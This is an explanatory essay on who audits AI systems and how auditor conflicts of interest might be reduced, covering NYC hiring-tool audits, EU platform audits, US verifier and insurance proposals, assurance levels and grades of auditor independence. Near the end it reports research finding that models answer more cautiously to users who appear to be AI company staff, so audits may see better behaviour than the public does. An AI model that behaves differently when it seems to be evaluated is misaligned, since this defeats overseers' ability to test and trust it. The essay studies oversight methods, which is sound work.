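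The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. It received only two in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). The low number is weak evidence that candidates were satisfied, because 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools never reached the department. Candidates may also not know that a tool assessed them, especially if the employer gave no notice.

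The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

According to *Null Compliance*, some of the weakness comes from the law itself, which gives the department no power to investigate proactively. But the department could have read 32 public documents more carefully without that power.

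### Where the New York law stands now

The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission.

In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described the department as better funded and more aggressive, with algorithmic decisions among its priorities. It advised businesses to list their automated employment tools. Like DLA Piper, WilmerHale is a law firm that sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to emphasise the risk. But The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine, too, had emphasised enforcing existing laws.

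New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create a city office for AI with an online complaint portal, according to Hoodline.

The *Null Compliance* and Gerchick counts are too old to show whether tougher enforcement has led more employers to post audits. Even if it has, the audits may not be more honest while employers still choose and pay the auditors.

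### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies much less room to decide whether they need an audit. The European Commission publishes a list of the platforms and search engines large enough for the act's special duties, and the provider of each must commission an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. This includes the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia.

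The scope is also much wider than in New York. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the act, such as assessing the risks its service creates, acting to reduce them and giving researchers access to data. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor has to recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't.

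The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information from the public version. The first reports came out in late 2024. Outsiders who find no report know that something is wrong, but they can't conclude the same about a New York employer that hasn't published one.

The platform still chooses its auditor. Article 37 bans fees that depend on the result and limits each auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform. It also bars the auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. The rules are sensible, but Gujarat had a stricter limit of three years and its auditors still filed false reports. An auditor that hopes to keep a large platform as a client for ten years has a strong incentive not to be harsh.

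European regulators have two advantages over New York's. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act, so an auditor's honest negative opinion could have consequences. It can also appoint its own experts and auditors to help monitor a platform, and its investigations provide a partial check on the commissioned audits. When the Commission finds a violation, as it did at X, anyone can check whether the platform's auditor also found it.

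The EU could reduce the conflict of interest without creating a new tax. It already charges the same platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervision. It could charge them for audits in a similar way and choose the auditors itself, although this would require changing the law.

### Licensed verifiers for the most capable models

Legislators in the United States are debating similar questions, mostly about catastrophic risks from the most capable models rather than unfair treatment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals from lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. The center is a digital-rights nonprofit that has long received some of its funding from technology companies. The center thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but it warns that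 evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. OpenAI has an interest in the blueprint because it would have to follow the resulting law.

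The leading proposal is for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government would decide what outcomes AI systems must achieve, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private IVOs to check whether systems achieve them. IVOs would compete for clients and develop their own tests. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their methods faster. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the main benefit as separating the people who build a system from those who test it and those who set the standard.

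Fathom is a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for IVOs, so its reputation depends partly on the idea's success. Fathom says on its website, in a note beside Axios' *Bill spotlight*, that it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, including from the leading AI companies.

Several legislatures have taken up the idea. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reviews the bills:

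- Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 under which a state agency can approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't fully protect it.
- California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. It failed in the 2026 session.
- Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.
- The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO.

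The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Congress had not passed it by early December. Its sponsors have an interest in promoting it as a workable compromise.

In the July version, the IVO would assess a company's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that a separate auditor would certify that the company was following its own framework. That is broader than a product test. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom described independent verification under an earlier draft as a "crash test of the products themselves". A company could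 have good procedures and still release a product that fails such a test.

### The conflict of interest in the IVO model

LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their independent verification organizations (IVOs). A strict verifier could lose clients to an easier one, the same problem that auditors of the Gujarat plants faced. Competition among verifiers would improve the tests only if developers preferred demanding ones.

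The government could take away a lax verifier's licence, but that threat works only if someone regularly checks the auditors' results. Gujarat's board had the power to ban dishonest auditors, yet false reporting was still widespread. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act gave IVOs some protection from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. This could encourage organisations to become verifiers, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

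Under a licensing system, the government could assign a verifier to each company and set the fee, rather than letting developers choose. This would answer most of LawAI's objection, but companies might resist giving confidential access to an organisation they hadn't picked.

### Insurance instead of auditors chosen by developers

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would assess the risk of harm, set the premium and pay claims if harm occurred. If a policy covered $1 billion and the insurer estimated a 1% chance of a full claim each year, it would expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. If its assessors missed a serious fault and the real chance was 3%, the insurer would pay an average of $30 million a year, whereas a verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

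Developers would still choose their insurers and look for the lowest price. But an insurer that attracted customers by underestimating risks would lose its own money, at least if claims arrived before the managers responsible had moved on. LawAI also argues that insurers can have better incentives than their customers. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours' houses but gets no reward for that. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of this protection, so it has a reason to encourage fireproofing.

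The insurance industry would gain customers who are legally required to buy its product, and it has ties to the campaign for audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, among the funders of AVERI, Miles Brundage's nonprofit, which promotes outside audits. Brundage thinks large businesses buying AI may also start to demand audits, which would give developers a commercial reason to pay for them.

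The main weakness of the plan is that insurers know too little. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that they can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. Without this information, they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. The market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. CSIS worries that a lack of insurance will hold back the use of AI. Its argument suggests that insurers would need reliable audits before they could replace weak ones.

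Insurance is less suitable for many of the harms that ethics auditors look for. An insurer loses money when people make successful claims, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that a biased score was responsible. A tool could therefore treat thousands of people unfairly without costing the insurer anything. The insurer would then have little reason to pay for a thorough audit, and might prefer not to have the evidence on file.

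### A common fund for assessors

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They used spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion, at which each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million.

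An independent nonprofit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Tlaie at SaferAI, where he developed tools for measuring such risks. Organisations that do this kind of work could benefit from the fund.

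The plan would prevent one company from dismissing an assessor after a bad report. But contributions would be voluntary at first, and the starting money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, a group formed by leading AI companies. If several companies disliked the fund's reports, they could cut their payments together. In Gujarat, the money came from outside the industry, and the pollution board required plants to accept their assigned auditors. An AI fund would be much stronger if a law set the contributions and guaranteed the assessors access.

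Hiring tools would be a good place to try the Gujarat design. The calculation is fairly standard, many employers use the same vendors, and a second auditor can check a result cheaply from the same records. If an audit costs $20,000 and a recheck costs $5,000, repeating the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues found would cost $2.32 million, and rechecking a random fifth of them would add about $115,000, or 5%.

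Charging the vendors would be most efficient, but *Null Compliance* notes that New York City can regulate local employers and not developers based elsewhere. The city could still collect a fixed fee from each employer, assign the auditors itself and let employers that use the same tool share the cost.

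## Who checks the auditors

If companies no longer choose their auditors, the auditors have less reason to be lenient, but they can still make mistakes. ProPublica had no stake in COMPAS, for instance, and its journalists still made a sampling error. There are six main ways to check an auditor's work:

| Check | How it works | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A recognised body examines an audit firm's skills, methods and independence | Unqualified firms, and firms that advise the clients they audit | A bad audit by a good firm |
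| Professional standards | The profession sets rules for evidence and reporting | Skipped steps and missing disclosures | Problems that no rule anticipated |
| Review of working papers | An oversight board reads the auditor's records, including confidential ones | Conclusions without enough evidence behind them | Anything the company hid from the auditor |
| Peer review | Other auditors assess the firm's work | Weak methods and poor reasoning | Blind spots that the reviewers share |
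| Legal liability | People who relied on a careless audit sue the auditor | Negligence that caused a provable loss | Harm that victims can't detect or can't afford to sue over |
| Rerunning published code | Anyone repeats the analysis | Wrong calculations and fragile conclusions | Invented data, and anything the auditor withheld |

Several of these checks need an agreed standard for a good audit. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no such standard existed for the most advanced AI in September 2026. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Few organisations could do that for a whole AI company, but an audit of one hiring tool's pass rates needs far fewer specialists, so it makes sense to accredit auditors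 for particular kinds of work. Brundage and colleagues propose this for audits of leading AI developers, with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialties.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 covers

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers one kind of AI auditor, the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its AI, and it has to meet a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to check whether a certifier is fit to judge the company.

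ISO/IEC 42006 builds on general rules for certifiers of any management system. Under those rules, a certifier can't help a client design its system and then certify it. The people who did the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate. The certifier also has to return at least once a year and reassess the whole system every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of an audit. The client can still choose and pay the certifier.

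A certificate of this kind covers how a vendor manages its product, not how the product behaves. Suppose a vendor of résumé-screening software has a policy of calculating impact ratios every three months. The certifier checks that the vendor does the calculations, records them and assigns someone to deal with bad results. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so the vendor could find a ratio of 0.7, record it, start work on a remedy and keep its certificate while employers continued to use the tool.

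The certificate still has some value, because a company that measures its impact ratios is more likely to notice a problem. But someone has to test the tool to find out how it treats applicants.

### What financial auditing learned from its scandals

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

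Before that board existed, large American accounting firms mainly reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, a favourable review that came out about a month after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts from investors, and Andersen had approved its accounts.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made several changes:

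- Firms that audit listed companies have to register with the new board, which inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them.
- Auditors have to keep their working papers for seven years.
- They can't sell many other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years.
- A committee of independent directors chooses the auditor, so that the managers who prepare the accounts don't.

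Companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts. In its 2023 inspections, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But the figure is high for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections.

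Auditors can also cheat on the inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after its staff used stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and revised the papers for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The Gujarat study's unannounced checks would be harder to defeat this way, because the colleges measured the pollution themselves instead of reading the auditor's account.

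Fear of ruin isn't a reliable safeguard either. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it already had the same reason to protect its name.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, is a strong argument for letting outsiders investigate too. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years, until €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. Financial Times journalists had reported suspicious accounting there well before then, and in 2019 Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of them.

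An oversight board for AI audits would have a harder job than its financial counterpart because it would have fewer settled rules to apply, and a product may have changed by the time an inspector looks at the audit. If the auditor didn't save the product's raw answers, the inspector might have nothing to check the report against. A board could still be useful in simple cases like the New York City bias audits, where the State Comptroller's staff found potential problems that the city had missed.

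### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how much an auditor took on trust. The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), would show this:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.
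- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions and wider coverage of the company's systems and procedures.
- AAL-4 demands enough access and scrutiny to rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI generally, AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and the higher levels once they become feasible. At each level, auditors should have access in proportion to the confidence they want to offer. This can include access to the model's internals, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff.

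The levels are for audits of safety and security at the leading developers, so they don't apply directly to a hiring tool. An auditor with deep access could still fail to compare pass rates for men and women, and a matched-pair test can reveal bias without any inside access.

An ethics auditor could still borrow the ideas of stating prominently how far the conclusions depend on the company's honesty and listing the conditions that would invalidate the findings. The auditor might write, for example, that the results expire when the vendor retrains the model or an employer changes the cut-off.

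### What the White House accord asks of auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord on the safety of the most advanced AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main terms, which describe four layers of control.

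Each company should monitor its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. The company should then "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

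Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal duties. The accord does allow that lawmakers might eventually turn the commitments into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

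Companies design their own controls, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work "as intended" even if the company intends them to block only the most obvious requests for help with a cyberattack. The four layers also don't require the company to publish the auditor's report, and they don't mention discrimination or other unfair treatment.

Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objected in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might even help design a company's controls and then assess them.

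Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain customers under such rules. Her description of the gaps is still correct, and other firms would have to meet the same requirements. She also warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers.

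In early December, the six companies agreed to some deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will start work before they know what some of the controls are supposed to achieve. This could help if they can criticise the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write the standards is less independent when judging the result. The companies haven't set a date for the auditors to finish.

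### What the states require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with the law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York also regulate these developers, but their laws rely mostly on what companies disclose about themselves (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

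From 1 January 2028, the audit duty applies to companies that develop advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. According to the Transparency Coalition, the law also includes rules on the auditor's access, keeping records and publishing results. How strict the independence requirement is in practice won't be known until the first audits.

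Other states have started with the auditors. Virginia is studying a licensing system, so it has no test of competence yet, and Connecticut has a small pilot. California's plan consists of two bills. SB 813 would have a state agency convene working groups to write standards for verification organisations. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and ban anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

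The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the two California bills, lists both as enacted in 2026, but LawAI reports that SB 813 failed that year, so the status of California's plan is unclear. Even if both bills are law, registration would only identify the auditors. The working groups would still have to decide what an auditor needs to know and which conflicts of interest are acceptable.

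### Grading an auditor's independence

These rules mostly treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. Their protocol is for AI agents, which can act without a person approving each step. One example is software that interviews job applicants and rejects some of them.

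Audits are graded on who controls the auditor. A company that reviews itself gets a 0, and a second team under the same management gets a 1. An outside firm that the company pays gets a 2. A 3 requires that someone other than the company appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access.

Evidence gets a grade from 0 to 3 for how hard it would be to fake. The agent's own account of what it did scores 0. Logs score 1 if the agent can't change them but its provider can. Records score 2 if they would reveal any later tampering. A score of 3 requires protection against records that are false when first written, for example with the secure hardware used for attestation.

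The remaining grade concerns the technology that the auditor shares with the product, which matters because auditors increasingly use AI too. If the same underlying model runs the product and grades its answers, it may miss the same faults in both roles. Suppose the product and an AI auditor each miss a share *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss a fault is:

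$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each misses 20% of faults independently, both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If every pair of *n* auditors has the correlation ρ, their combined opinion is worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

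If the errors of AI auditors have a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges. An auditor who uses AI to grade a chatbot's answers should therefore use a model from a different family than the chatbot's, and have people check a random sample of the grades.

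The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, technology and evidence. Suppose the vendor of the interviewing software pays an outside firm, which uses only human reviewers and relies on the vendor's ordinary logs. The firm would get a 2 for control, a 3 for technology and a 1 for evidence, so the audit would get a 1 overall. Readers need all three grades to see whether the weakness is the firm's independence or its evidence.

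Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate that a conventional internal audit combining a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They calculated this figure from assumptions, not from measurements of real audits. One assumption is that a shared cause explains 90% of the misses by an AI auditor from the same model family. The calculation is better evidence that shared technology can be a serious problem than of how serious it usually is.

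Even a grade of 3 doesn't show that the auditor looked at the right things. Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss a collection of web records in which 74 files were exactly as long as the recording tool's size limit, so the tool had probably cut them short. A secure signature would prove that nobody had altered such a file, but not that it was complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to declare whether each important observation finished, what population it came from and what they excluded.

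The grades also leave out personal loyalty. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who work inside a company and join its staff for drinks on Friday nights find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would reduce this risk, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

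### Accreditation or open replication

Accreditation is most useful when the public can't see the evidence. If an auditor reads a company's private records, outsiders can't repeat the work, so they need some assurance that the auditor is competent and has no serious conflict of interest. The company also has good reason to check who will see its secrets.

Open replication is better than a review of the audit firm when the auditor can publish the inputs, answers and code. Outsiders then don't have to trust the auditor's qualifications, and they can find errors that a review of the firm would miss, as Barenstein did with ProPublica's data. But nobody has a duty to rerun an audit, and most audits attract far less attention than ProPublica's did.

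Replication works best when the people doing it differ from the original auditors. In a software experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, 27 programs written independently from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Similarly, many specialists who reused ProPublica's file missed the same error.

Outsiders may also see a different product from the one accredited auditors test. In August 2026, Transluce reported that leading models change their behaviour according to who appears to be using them. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company employees. An accredited auditor who works through an employee's account could therefore get better results than the public does. A journalist with an ordinary account could detect the difference.

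This is why a rule like the one in AB 1405 is worrying. If "AI audit" covers any test of a product against a standard, a ban on unregistered auditors could stop a newspaper from testing a chatbot's voting advice or a university group from sending matched résumés to a hiring tool. Registration might be cheap, but it would give officials some power over their critics. The danger is smaller if the ban covers only audits that a law requires.

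Accreditation could also shut people out indirectly. Brundage and colleagues suggest safe harbours for researchers who follow established best practices. If lawmakers accepted only accreditation as proof of good practice, journalists and academics without it could lose legal protection even though their work remained lawful. Platforms could use the same rule as an excuse to suspend unaccredited auditors' accounts.

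Financial auditing divides the work sensibly. Only a registered firm can sign the official audit of an American listed company, but anyone can study the published accounts and say they look wrong. AI regulators could similarly require accreditation for audits that satisfy a legal duty or need confidential access, and leave everyone free to test products and publish the results. They could also require accredited auditors to release whatever code and data they safely can, and pay outsiders to recheck a random sample.
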